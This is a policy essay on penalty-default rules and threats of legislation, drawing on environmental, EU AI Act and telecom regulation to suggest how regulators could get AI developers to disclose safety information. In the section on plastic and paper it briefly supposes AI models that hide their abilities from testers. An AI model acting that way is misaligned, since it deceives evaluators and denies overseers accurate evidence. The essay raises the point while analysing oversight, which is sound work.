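Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits for common pollutants, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. If a state does not produce an acceptable plan, the EPA must impose a federal one. A state has three years to submit its plan after a new limit, the EPA has a year to approve or reject it, and the EPA then has two years to issue its own plan if necessary.

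A federal plan need not be stricter than a good state plan, but Karkkainen argues that states fear losing control over which factories have to cut pollution and where new ones can open. Most states had regulated air pollution poorly before Congress stepped in, but the vast majority now have approved plans. Between 1983 and 2002, carbon monoxide in the air fell by 65 percent and lead by 94 percent, though national rules for fuel and vehicles presumably contributed to these declines too. In 2003, 126 million people still lived in areas that exceeded at least one pollution limit.

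Critics doubt that the EPA could carry out its threat against many states at once, because it lacks the staff, money and technical knowledge to write and run their plans. Officials also worry about the political consequences of rejecting a state's plan. The EPA relies on the states for much of its information, so a state can submit an optimistic forecast and hope that nobody checks it. Karkkainen accepts that the threat may be weaker in practice than in theory, but still calls the scheme "at least" moderately successful.

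The number of silent parties therefore affects *q*. The EPA could probably write a plan for one stubborn state, but not for 50. An AI agency would have the same problem if the default required its own staff to test every silent developer's models. It might manage one developer, but five could overwhelm it, and the developers would know that. A default that forbids certain uses of an untested model takes much less work to apply, though someone still has to check that developers obey it.

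Congress used a similar design for water pollution but left out firm deadlines. States were supposed to list polluted rivers and lakes and cap the pollution entering them, and the EPA was to step in if they failed. The states and the EPA largely ignored these duties until the late 1980s. Then citizens sued, arguing that a state that persistently submitted nothing had in effect submitted an inadequate list, so the EPA had to act. Several courts agreed. The Clinton administration later wrote an ambitious rule to revive the programme, but the Bush administration suspended and then withdrew it. The lawsuits show that outsiders can raise *q* when an agency is reluctant to act, though in this case the suits came many years late.

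### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who can get a loan. These duties are mandatory, and developers cannot opt out of them. But they were due to start on a fixed date, so they show how well such a date holds as it approaches.

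The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed two of the Act's start dates. For systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the first of these duties would have started. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original schedule.

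The new law attributes the postponement mainly to delays in producing technical standards and other guidance, and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies. According to the law, keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

The standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into technical steps, and regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were due to start, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two standards bodies adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to finish by the last quarter of 2026.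 Even then, the Commission would have to review the standards before companies could rely on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, wrote that many of the people involved were not surprised by the delay. He described the size of the task and the disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

But missing standards are only part of the explanation. A company can comply without a standard, although it must then work out its own methods and risk a regulator disagreeing with them. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had said in April 2025 that it might offer temporary alternatives, but the guidance was late too. Standards also could not make up for missing authorities. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Commission's own list still showed several countries without one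 in September 2026.

### Was lateness rewarded?

Companies that had put off preparing benefited from the new timetable, while those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money more than a year before they needed to. According to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission estimated that the change would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

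Some companies will benefit from the postponement for longer, because the duties do not apply to most systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement extends it to systems launched in the extra months. The exemption is less useful for AI that developers update often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

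The standards bodies, the Commission and national governments missed the deadlines. The evidence here does not show that companies caused the delay, though industry groups did ask for more time. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued for a pause because standards and guidance were missing, and a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta supported the later dates. Consumer and civil-society groups objected. The Commission called the changes technical and did not carry out a separate impact assessment, so it had no full comparison of the savings with the protection people would lose.

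The postponement may have been the right decision by the summer of 2026, because some countries had nobody to enforce the duties and companies would have had to guess what some of the duties meant. Lawmakers made the mistake earlier, when they set a date that could work only if several other bodies finished on time, even though those bodies lost little by being late.

The American land ban took effect if the standards were late, so waste companies wanted them quickly. Companies that disliked the European duties had no reason to hurry, because late standards postponed the duties. The Commission's first proposal would have written this incentive to delay into the law. The high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, so faster standards would have meant earlier duties, with December 2027 and August 2028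 as the latest dates. The Council and Parliament replaced this with fixed dates, which a Parliament spokesperson told Pinsent Masons would be clearer and more predictable.

The fixed dates removed that reward for slowness, but companies have now seen lawmakers move a date once. The new law says the Commission "should ensure" that the supporting measures are ready in time, but sets no consequence if they are not. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels has only given itself more time.

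AI developers must have a way to exit the default from the day it starts. If they are stuck under it because an agency has not finished its test methods, they will have a good argument for postponing it, and legislators will probably accept that argument. The statute could provide a crude exit until the methods are ready, such as letting approved experts test the model for a month.

### Who can cancel the default?

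Before relying on a default, its designer should list everyone who can stop it, including people who can do so by failing to act.

| Who can stop it | How | What it costs them | Who will notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Repeals or postpones it | A vote, but less effort if the change is part of a larger bill | Everyone |
| Legislature | Gives the agency too little money | Very little | Mostly specialists |
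| Agency | Rewrites a key definition | A formal procedure and probably lawsuits | Everyone affected |
| Agency | Puts off a decision, or accepts weak evidence | Almost nothing | Perhaps only the developer |
| Standards body or testing laboratory | Finishes late | Some embarrassment | People who follow its work |
| Court | Blocks the rule | A company must sue and win | Everyone |

The easiest and least visible ways to block the default need the most attention. If the default takes effect on a fixed date, the agency can't stop it by waiting. Publishing the reasons for each approval makes weak evidence easier to spot, and a right to sue lets outsiders challenge an agency that does nothing.

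Publicity alone will not protect a default. The European postponement was public, and the two parliamentary committees in charge still backed it by 101 votes to 9. A legislature could discourage postponement by limiting each delay to 90 days, requiring a separate vote for each extension, and denying any exemption to models released during the delay. A later legislature could repeal these conditions, but while they were in force, developers could not count on getting a new extension every 90 days.

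## What European industries did when threatened with environmental and transport legislation

In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies concede more when a law is more likely. European governments have used the threat of legislation on industries since the 1970s, usually by announcing a binding rule and waiting for companies to offer an alternative. Companies have often responded with promises, but less often with the new information that a fallback rule is meant to produce.

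### Plastic and paper

Makers of PVC, a common plastic, and makers of paper both adopted voluntary environmental commitments at the European level. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared the two industries to find out whether companies regulate themselves only under threat. They found that the threat of legislation prompted the industries to act, but that officials had only weak control over them once they had averted it. One industry then performed better than the other, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to differences in market incentives.

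A company that can sell what it recycles, or use it in place of a more expensive raw material, has a reason to keep a promise to recycle even if nobody is checking. If recycled material costs more than new material, each company would rather leave the work to others. By the same reasoning, AI developers will probably keep a promise to test whether their models follow instructions, because customers pay for models that do. They may be less reliable about testing whether a model hides its abilities from testers.

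Héritier and Lehmkuhl report in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* that the two industries needed at least a faint threat to carry out what they had agreed, and that monitoring by campaign groups was not enough. The Commission also never officially recognised the industries' standards, though recognition might have rewarded them for doing well. The study is about what the industries did, not what officials learned, but officials with weak control are poorly placed to demand information.

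### The car makers' promise

In 1996 the EU's environment ministers decided that new cars should emit an average of no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted binding limits. The European Commission preferred an agreement with the industry, but in June 1998 it promised to consider legislation if the talks failed. A month later the European car makers' association, ACEA, made an offer on behalf of 11 companies. The Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) recommended accepting it.

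The companies promised that the new cars they sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 g/km by 2008. The average for all new cars in 1995 was 186 g/km, so the promised cut was about 70 percent of what the ministers wanted. The Commission hoped that taxes and fuel-economy labels would achieve the rest.

The European Commission kept the threat of legislation in place after the companies made their promise. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), it said it intended to propose a law if the companies missed the target or made too little progress, unless they were not to blame. It would judge progress mainly by whether average emissions had fallen to between 165 and 170 g/km by 2003. IEEP's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022) lists a monitoring scheme that the EU set up in 2000 so that officials would not have to rely on the industry's own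 emissions figures.

Japanese and Korean car makers made similar promises with slightly looser timetables, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The table compares the promises with the official 2003 averages from a later European Commission progress report. The last column shows how fast each group still had to improve.

| Car makers | Average in 2003 | Interim target | Final target | Cut still needed per year |
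|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 163 g/km | 165–170 g/km in 2003 | 140 g/km in 2008 | 4.6 g/km |
| Japanese | 172 g/km | 165–175 g/km in 2003 | 140 g/km in 2009 | 5.3 g/km |
| Korean | 179 g/km | 165–170 g/km in 2004 | 140 g/km in 2009 | 6.5 g/km |

The European companies passed an easy interim test. If emissions had fallen steadily from 186 g/km in 1995 to 140 in 2008, they would have reached about 158 by 2003. The interim range let the companies leave more than half the reduction for the last five of the 13 years. Officials could see that the companies were behind a steady pace, but they had tied their threat mainly to the range.

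In 2007 new cars still emitted an average of 158 g/km of CO2, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. Carmakers had made 28 of the 46 grams of cuts they had promised, and had a year or two left to make the other 18. The Commission concluded that the promises had achieved "a solid CO2 reduction" but less than it had hoped, and it proposed a law. Wurzel, Zito and Jordan report in *From government towards governance* (2013) that the car industry lobbied fiercely, and that the leaders of Germany and France obtained lower fines and more flexible rules than the Commission wanted. The EU adopted the law in 2009, with a target of 130 g/km phased in between 2012 and 2015.

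The Commission therefore carried out its threat, but 11 years passed between the promise and the law. The law took full effect seven years after the companies were supposed to reach 140 g/km. Until then, the companies risked only damage to their public image, as Cordes (2000) pointed out in the newspaper European Voice. A Greenpeace adviser told Cordes that industries often proposed voluntary agreements to buy time.

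The agreement produced some information, because officials published average emissions every year and outsiders could compare them with the target. *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, warned before the deadline that car makers were moving too slowly. Officials probably learned less about what the companies could do. ACEA was supposed to assess in 2003 whether its members could get closer to 120 g/km by 2012, but a company that said this would be easy would have risked a stricter target.

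The average also came from a laboratory test, not from measurements on the road. When the Commission judged the companies' progress, it adjusted the results by 0.7 percent to account for a change in the test procedure (European Commission, 2010). The promises also encouraged car makers to sell more diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars but more of some other pollutants. An AI developer could likewise improve its one published safety score while other risks grew.

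Nobody knows what car makers would have done without the agreement, so its contribution to the improvement is hard to estimate. If emissions would have fallen by 1 g/km a year anyway, the agreement accounts for 16 g/km of the 28 g/km reduction by 2007. If they would have fallen by 2 g/km a year, it accounts for only 4 g/km.

### Gentlemen's agreements in Germany

Germany used voluntary environmental agreements more than any other EU country except the Netherlands. Wurzel and colleagues report that the European Environment Agency counted 93 in Germany and 107 in the Netherlands in the mid-1990s. Dutch agreements from the 1990s were mostly binding contracts, but the German ones had no legal force, and most did not require independent monitoring.

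*The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy* (Töller 2013) covers 13 regulatory disputes over health, pollution, waste and climate between 1977 and 2005. Typically the government proposed a binding rule, an industry association offered a voluntary one instead, and the two sides negotiated. Companies then did most of what they had promised. In the early 1980s, for example, industry agreed to reduce the asbestos in building materials and to stop using it in construction after 1990. It complied fully, and German builders no longer used asbestos by the time a ban was in place in the 1990s.

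Companies can keep a promise without solving the problem. The aerosol industry met its targets for using less CFC, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, in spray cans, but by the late 1980s Germany's total CFC production had not fallen. An AI developer could similarly remove a dangerous ability from its chatbot, as promised, and keep selling that ability in another product.

The government's threats were also weaker than they looked. A German ban on a product could count as an illegal barrier to trade within Europe. Germany had to notify the Commission of such a ban and might then have to wait up to a year, or give way to a European rule. Töller found that this problem encouraged voluntary agreements in ten of the 13 cases. In 1989 the environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, told parliament that this was one reason the government had chosen voluntary agreements for CFCs, and denied that the government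 lacked the "backbone" to face industry.

When Germany did legislate, the process could be slow. Manufacturers agreed in 1984 to stop using the wood preservative PCP and did so by the following April. The government then banned it as well, but France challenged the Commission's approval of the ban in court, and the legal position became certain only ten years after the voluntary agreement. Officials who preferred voluntary agreements because they were faster were therefore not necessarily being weak.

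Still, the number of agreements is a poor measure of how much companies feared regulation. The government adopted an average of 6.8 a year while Angela Merkel was environment minister, from 1994 to 1998, when it wanted to show businesses it was serious about deregulation. The average fell to 1.7 under her successor, Jürgen Trittin of the Green Party, who preferred binding rules, though European directives were also replacing national rules by then. Many of the 1990s agreements may owe more to the government's reluctance to regulate than to the industry's fear of regulation.

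The consequences companies faced did not always match their performance. Some agreements on packaging waste clearly failed but continued for years because the upper house of parliament would not pass a law. The agreement on scrap cars succeeded, but the government ended it because European law required a binding rule. The threat of legislation gives a company little reason to keep its promise if it expects the same treatment either way.

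These agreements seem to have generated little new knowledge. Töller identifies only one agreement that anyone expected to do so. It concerned EDTA, a chemical with no suitable substitute, and relied on networks of experts. In several other cases, including PCP and CFCs, the law demanded more scientific proof of harm than officials had, and the makers of the substance had no reason to help provide it. A fallback rule would have restricted the substance until its makers provided evidence that it was safe.

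### A threat that broke up an agreement

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a case in which a threat seems to have wrecked the agreement it was meant to promote. The case concerned a standard container for moving goods around Europe by road, rail and water. International shipping containers waste space when loaded with the pallets that European warehouses use, so transport companies had developed many other containers, most of them incompatible with one another.

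In 1997 a technical committee agreed on the outline of a common container design. Companies that combine road and rail transport dominated the committee, and the design suited them best, but it also had advantages for others. The container could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in a similar international container, and ships could stack it.

In 2003 the Commission proposed making the design an official European standard. Companies would still be free to use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further laws to promote the new one and refused to give details. Rumours spread that governments would offer tax breaks for using the new container and eventually ban the alternatives. According to Meyer, who interviewed 18 people for the study, the industry found the threat very credible.

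Many companies had stayed off the committee because taking part was expensive and they might never have to use its design. Road hauliers, barge operators and short-sea shippers then joined, and the committee no longer had enough support to hold a vote. Barge operators complained to politicians that many barges could fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrow enough for their ships, which made it too narrow for the pallets. National ministers dropped the proposal after one round of discussion, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008.

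Meyer's explanation is that some companies would welcome a law that forced their competitors to adopt the design they prefer. When little is at stake, a small group with similar needs can agree on a standard while other companies ignore it. A threat of legislation raises the stakes, so the others get involved. It also gives them more places to block the agreement, since a law needs the support of both ministers and parliament.

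The committee might have failed even without the threat. It had agreed on its outline in 1997, but six years later the industry had still not adopted it. The Commission also lost enthusiasm when officials with different ideas about transport gained influence. Since the Commission could not pass a law alone, its threat was never as certain as companies believed.

The negotiations failed, but they produced information. The committee had consistently argued that no container could suit both European pallets and the equipment for international containers. A shipping company's representative pointed out that an existing thin-walled design would suit both. Committee members had little reason to publicise that design, but their competitors had an incentive to do so.

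A regulator that lets a few leading AI developers write the conditions for exemption from a default rule may therefore get an agreement quickly but never hear the best objections to it. If competitors can comment on the conditions but not veto them, they can point out weaknesses without blocking sound conditions.

### How far to trust these cases

Researchers did not choose these cases at random, so nobody can use them to estimate how often threats succeed. Töller picked the "most interesting and complex" disputes in each field, Meyer wrote about the containers because they contradicted the usual theory, and Héritier and Eckert studied two industries that had made commitments. These choices suited the researchers' aim of understanding how threats work, but they could miss failed threats, such as when a minister threatens a law, the industry ignores the threat, and nothing further happens.

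It is also hard to know what a law would have achieved in place of each promise. The car industry missed the target in its agreement, but a law passed in 1998 might have been weak too, given how much the industry softened the 2009 law. If a government had spent ten years fighting over a strict limit, emissions might have ended up higher than they did under the agreement.

All of these governments threatened rules that did not yet exist. No company was already subject to harsh terms that would lift only when it provided evidence. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for fallback rules, because these cases cannot show that a default already in law is more convincing than a threat.

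### What made promises easier to keep

Even so, the cases suggest that agreement is easier when few companies are involved, as the container committee found before 2003, but that having few companies can also lead to collusion. Agreements among competitors can amount to cartels. Germany's competition authority tolerated voluntary agreements for years, but in 1996 it intervened against a planned one on packaging waste. A default that each AI developer can leave separately should largely avoid both the difficulty of reaching agreement and the risk of collusion, because developers do not have to agree with one another.

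A promise is easier to check if it sets a measurable target. The car makers promised a number, so everyone could see when they missed it. German industry's first climate promise, in 1995, was so vague that critics regarded it as unambitious, and industry had to replace it with a stronger one a year later. An AI developer's promise to "test our models responsibly" would be just as hard to check. The developer could instead promise to give outside experts 30 days to try to defeat its safeguards, and to report every successful attempt to the regulator.

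The threat of legislation also has to continue after an agreement is made. Officials kept up the threat against the car makers, but the interim target was easy and a new law still had to pass, so the companies had years to fall behind. Under a fallback rule, the default could apply again within weeks to a developer that stopped meeting the exit conditions. This would require regular checks, which would also keep producing information after the developer's first submission.

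Finally, the companies have to find the division of costs tolerable. Suppose two car makers sell equal numbers of cars, and one company's cars emit an average of 150 g/km while the other's emit 200. To reach a joint average of 140, they could both aim for 140, which means cuts of 10 and 60 g/km, or they could each cut emissions by 20 percent, which means cuts of 30 and 40. The company with lower emissions will prefer the first plan and its competitor the second. The European car makers' promise covered their combined sales, so a company could fall behind without breaking a promise of its own. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *Self-Regulation by Associations*, ask whether an industry needs a threat only when it has to divide costs in this way.

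AI developers would not have to divide a joint target among themselves under a fallback rule, but the exit conditions could still be much harder for some of them to meet than for others. For example, a company that lets anyone download its models cannot rely on filters that run on its own servers, so it could not meet a condition based on such filters. It would then have good reason to campaign against the whole scheme, as the barge operators did. Before an agency publishes the conditions, it should find out which developers would bear the largest burden and check whether the extra burden reflects extra danger.

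## What telecom companies revealed when a regulator could set the terms

The governments that bargained with car makers and container companies were threatening rules that did not exist yet. Telecom regulators also lacked information, because only the phone companies knew what their networks cost and could do. But in the United States, after 1996, the fallback was already law. If a company and its rivals failed to agree on terms, a regulator would set them.

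### A duty to negotiate, with a deadline

In the 1990s, a new company that wanted to offer local phone service could not afford to run its own wire to every home. It had to rent parts of the network from the incumbent, the established local phone company, which did not want to help a competitor. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave new companies a right to rent, and section 251 (U.S. Code, 2015) requires incumbents to negotiate the terms in good faith.

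Good faith is hard to enforce, so section 252 of the U.S. Code adds a timetable. After an entrant asks for access, the two companies can agree on almost any terms, including ones that depart from the Act's standards. If they have not agreed after 135 days, either company has until day 160 to ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate. The commission must settle every open issue within nine months of the original request. It must base prices on cost, though it may allow a reasonable profit. If the state fails to act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must take over within 90 days of learning of the failure.

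An incumbent could therefore delay an entrant for some months but could not keep it out by saying nothing. It could avoid arbitrated terms only by offering terms the entrant preferred.

The Act also made secrecy risky. Whoever asked for arbitration had to give the commission and the other side all the relevant documents on the disputed issues, and the other side then had 25 days to respond. The commission could demand more information from both. If a company unreasonably failed to supply it, the commission could decide on the "best information available" from any source, which might well be the company's rival. The commission had to publish an agreement within ten days of approving it, and other entrants could claim the same terms.

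Davis and Zearfoss (1996) found that Congress had not defined arbitration or mediation in the Act. A Senate staff member told them that the committee had meant the states to work out the details.

### Prices for states that were not ready

In August 1996 the FCC told the states to calculate the cost of providing a line or a switch with the most efficient technology then available, keeping only the existing locations of the incumbent's exchanges. The FCC called this method TELRIC, for "total element long-run incremental cost". It disregarded what the incumbent had actually spent. If the incumbent had paid $900 for equipment that an efficient company could now replace for $500, the calculation started from $500.

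Some states could not finish such a study in time for their first arbitrations, so the FCC supplied default prices. The Florida Public Service Commission's *FCC 96-325*, a summary of the order, lists them. For example, an entrant would pay 0.2 to 0.4 cents a minute for switching a local call and would get a discount of 17 to 25 percent on any incumbent service it resold. Most of the other defaults were ceilings. The defaults lapsed as soon as a state set its own prices from a cost study.

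The FCC considered these prices reasonable and did not intend them as a punishment, so they were not penalty defaults in the strict sense. They could still draw out information, because one side had a reason to correct a price that was too low and the other a price that was too high. An incumbent whose costs were above the ceiling had a reason to open its books and help the state finish its study. If its costs were well below the ceiling, the incumbent had no such reason, but its rivals did, since a study would cut what they paid.

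The order also put the burden of proof on the party that knew the network. An incumbent that refused a connection as technically impossible had to prove this to the state commission. An incumbent that thought the pricing method would ruin it could ask the FCC for relief, but only if it provided specific information about its own case.

### Why final-offer arbitration discourages exaggeration

An arbitrator who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator has to choose one of the two.

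Suppose an entrant offers $10 a month for a line. Both companies think the arbitrator is equally likely to value the line at any figure from $10 to $18. The arbitrator will pick the offer closer to its own valuation. The table shows how the incumbent fares with different offers.

| Incumbent's offer | Price if the arbitrator splits the difference | Chance that the arbitrator picks the incumbent's offer | Average price under final-offer arbitration |
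|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | $12 | 75% | $13 |
| $18 | $14 | 50% | $14 |
| $22 | $16 | 25% | $13 |
| $26 | $18 | 0% | $10 |

When the arbitrator splits the difference, the incumbent gets another 50 cents for every extra dollar it asks for. Under final-offer arbitration, the incumbent does best by asking for $18 and earns less if it asks for more.

An offer of $18 is still high because the arbitrator in this example knows so little. If the incumbent's records convince the arbitrator that the line costs between $15 and $17, the incumbent can ask for $17 and will certainly beat an offer of $10, so the entrant has to raise its offer. If the incumbent withholds its records and the arbitrator relies on the entrant's estimate of $10 to $12, an offer of $18 will certainly lose. An incumbent with high costs therefore gains by documenting them, while one whose real cost is $8 will withhold its records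 and hope that the entrant overestimates the cost.

The FCC adopted final-offer arbitration for cases that it took over from a state. Under the FCC's *Arbitration and mediation of agreements by the Commission pursuant to section 252(e)(5)* (2020), the arbitrator can choose between the companies' whole packages or decide issue by issue. The package form is harsher, since a company can lose everything else it asked for because of one outrageous demand. After the final offers arrive, the arbitrator must wait at least 15 days so that the companies can look at each other's offers and perhaps settle. Both offers must comply with the Act. If one does not, or if in unique circumstances another result would serve the Act better, the arbitrator can ask for new offers or impose different terms. Without this exception, the arbitrator might have to choose between two bad offers.

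States remained free to arbitrate in their own way, so the FCC's method governed only a small part of the bargaining. But the federal fallback was a credible threat. In 2002 a small company, Cavalier Telephone, asked the FCC to take the place of Virginia's commission in a dispute with Verizon, and the FCC issued its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) in December of the next year.

### What came out about costs

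In a typical pricing case, the incumbent and the entrants each presented an economic model of the same network, and each side's experts attacked the other's model. State commissioners usually took some figures from each model, according to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Verizon v. FCC*. The summary calls the proceedings "surprisingly smooth-running".

People can learn from arguments like these only if they can see inside the models. Gabel (1996) advised regulators to insist that a cost model fully disclose its assumptions, algorithms and data, and to reject unrealistic guesses about how heavily customers would use the equipment. But *Separate Statement of Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy* (2003) criticized TELRIC as too hypothetical and as "a black box" that gave different states different prices for reasons unrelated to actual costs.

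The FCC based prices on a hypothetical efficient network partly because prices based on past spending would have left regulators dependent on incumbents, who knew far more than anyone else about what they had spent. Entrants could model an efficient network almost as well as incumbents could. The FCC therefore needed less of the incumbents' private information, but it also learned less about the networks that actually existed.

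One of the incumbents' figures shows why informed opponents were useful. The incumbents told the Supreme Court that TELRIC would amount to confiscation because it valued their network at about $180 billion, while their balance sheets listed it at $342 billion. The Court pointed out that the larger figure ignored depreciation. After depreciation, the plant was worth $166 billion, or $188 billion with a generous allowance for working capital. The $180 billion was also too low because it left out equipment for advanced services, so almost no gap remained. Anyone who understood utility accounts could have found the depreciated figure in a public FCC report, but few people outside the industry would have known to look.

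### Six years of uncertainty

The default prices had hardly any time to work. On 15 October 1996, about ten weeks after the FCC issued its order, a federal appeals court suspended the pricing rules (TFI 1996), including the default prices. The same court struck down the pricing rules in 1997. The Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in 1999, the appeals court rejected TELRIC on different grounds in 2000, and the Supreme Court upheld the method in May 2002.

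Arbitration continued while the case was open, and some states adopted TELRIC prices during that time. But for almost six years, incumbents could hope that a court would replace the pricing method with one that paid them more. That hope gave them less reason to make generous offers, or to hand over data that a state might use to set a low price permanently.

The argument continued after the Supreme Court's decision, and the FCC opened a review of TELRIC in 2003. In a statement published by the FCC (2003), one commissioner said that companies had challenged the rules "in almost every forum" since their adoption. The courts also struck down part of a separate set of rules about which pieces of the network incumbents had to rent out, so the FCC (2004) had to start again on those rules.

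It is hard to say how much competition the scheme produced. Entrants reported investing $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and incumbents did not dispute the figure. Yet a Justice Department petition, citing an FCC report of August 2000, put the incumbents' share of local phone revenue at about 94 percent. By 2003 competitors were serving more than 18 million lines through resale or rented parts of the network. The evidence of what regulators learned is the pair of competing models in each state, not these figures. The Act gave both sides a reason to build the models, and the lawsuits did not stop them from doing so.

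### BT makes its own staff into customers

British Telecom (BT) owned nearly all the lines between British homes and telephone exchanges, so its competitors had to rent lines from it. They complained that BT gave its own retail business better service, but this was hard to prove because BT's retail staff ordered lines differently from competitors.

The regulator, Ofcom, reviewed the industry in 2004 and 2005. It could refer BT to the Competition Commission, which could spend up to two years investigating and might then order a break-up. BT offered legally binding promises instead. Ofcom accepted more than 230 of them in September 2005 and dropped the referral. A competitor that lost money because BT broke one of these promises could sue.

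BT put its local network into a new division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006. For the main products, BT's retail business had to order from Openreach at the same prices, on the same timescales and through the same computer systems as other telecom companies. A board with a majority of independent members checked whether BT complied and published reports.

This arrangement got around the problem of secrecy because Ofcom could compare how quickly Openreach connected lines for BT and for others, without having to work out how quickly it could connect a line if it really tried. BT could no longer make the service worse for its competitors without getting the same service itself. The number of lines that competitors had taken over rose from roughly 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than 5 million three years later. Ofcom had also been pushing down the rental price, so the promises were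 not the only cause of the increase.

Equal treatment revealed little about decisions that affected everyone equally. BT still controlled Openreach's budget, and competitors could not tell whether BT was holding back investment in new fibre lines to suit its own plans. In 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT had too much influence over these decisions and proposed making Openreach a legally separate company. BT offered less, and in November Ofcom announced that it would seek the European Commission's approval to impose the separation. BT agreed to it in March 2017. Openreach now has its own board and staff, though BT still owns it.

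BT made its large concessions, in 2005 and 2017, when Ofcom was close to using a power it already had. The uncertainty of a referral probably helped, because BT could estimate the cost of its promises but not what the Competition Commission might do.

### Roaming: threats, then a price list

European mobile companies charged customers high prices for using their phones abroad, and national regulators could do little about it. When a German visitor made a call in Spain, the Spanish network charged the visitor's German network a wholesale price, which the German network passed on to the visitor. A Spanish regulator that cut the wholesale price would mainly help Germans, and a German regulator had no authority over the Spanish network.

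The European Commission raided companies' offices in 2001 and brought formal charges against British operators in 2004 and German ones in 2005, alleging that their wholesale roaming prices were unfairly high. In 2005 its telecoms commissioner, Viviane Reding, opened a website comparing roaming prices and urged the companies to cut them. Prices stayed high until she announced in early 2006 that she would propose a law. That June, six large operators promised to lower their average wholesale price to 45 cents a minute by October and 36 cents a year later.

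The EU legislated anyway. From the summer of 2007, companies had to offer customers a tariff of no more than 49 cents a minute for calls made while abroad and 24 cents for calls received there, before tax. The law capped the average wholesale price at 30 cents, below what the six operators had promised. Four companies challenged the law, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2010.

The companies' offer showed that they could accept 36 cents, which they had not admitted while Reding was only appealing to them. Neither the offer nor the law revealed how much lower they could go. The Commission had based its proposed caps on multiples of the fees that mobile networks charge one another for connecting calls, and regulators already knew those fees. Retail prices then settled just below the caps. A company had nothing to gain from proving that its costs were lower, and one that claimed higher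 costs could not escape the cap by submitting a cost study.

### Do European regulators learn through penalty defaults?

In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) argue that the EU often sets broad goals, lets national authorities pursue them in different ways, makes the authorities explain their results to one another, and then revises the goals. They call this "experimentalist governance". Under the EU's 2002 telecom rules, for instance, national regulators had to send draft decisions that might affect the single market to the Commission and to each other, and take account of the comments. A regulator that ignored a Commission recommendation had to give its reasons.

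Peer review of this kind could easily become a formality. Sabel and Zeitlin think penalty defaults often prevent this. They extend the idea from a single contract to a long relationship in which everyone's knowledge, including the companies', soon becomes unreliable. If the parties do not share and act on what they know, the authorities impose a rule that all the parties fear.

Their main example comes from electricity. From 1998, regulators, ministries, network operators, traders and consumer groups met twice a year in the Florence Forum to work out how to trade power across borders. One difficult question was what networks should charge for carrying it. When talks stalled, the Commission threatened to use competition law, which might have left a stubborn company worse off than a compromise would. The EU put solutions from the Forum into law in 2003.

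Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish this from the "shadow of hierarchy", in which the government could do the job itself, though less well. In their cases, they write, hierarchy "has itself become a shadow", and the official solution is so clumsy that everyone dreads it. Competition law deals with one case at a time and could never have produced a workable system of charges.

They describe how these institutions were meant to work and say there was not enough evidence to fully assess the results. Their telecom example is also about regulators learning from other regulators, and it does not show that a penalty default made a phone company disclose anything.

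#### When is a threat necessary?

Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, later wrote that penalty defaults support many experimentalist systems but not all. These threats are meant to bring in reluctant parties, and they can come from a court judgment, a Commission decision or even a consumer boycott. Uncertainty is the more basic condition, because people who do not know which policy would suit them have a reason to explore the question together. A threat therefore seems to matter most for parties who already know that an honest answer would hurt their interests.

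The timing of threats also matters. In *Global Experimentalist Governance*, De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014) regard threats such as trade sanctions as indispensable in the early years of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Committees of experts from industry and elsewhere then worked out which substitutes were feasible in each sector.

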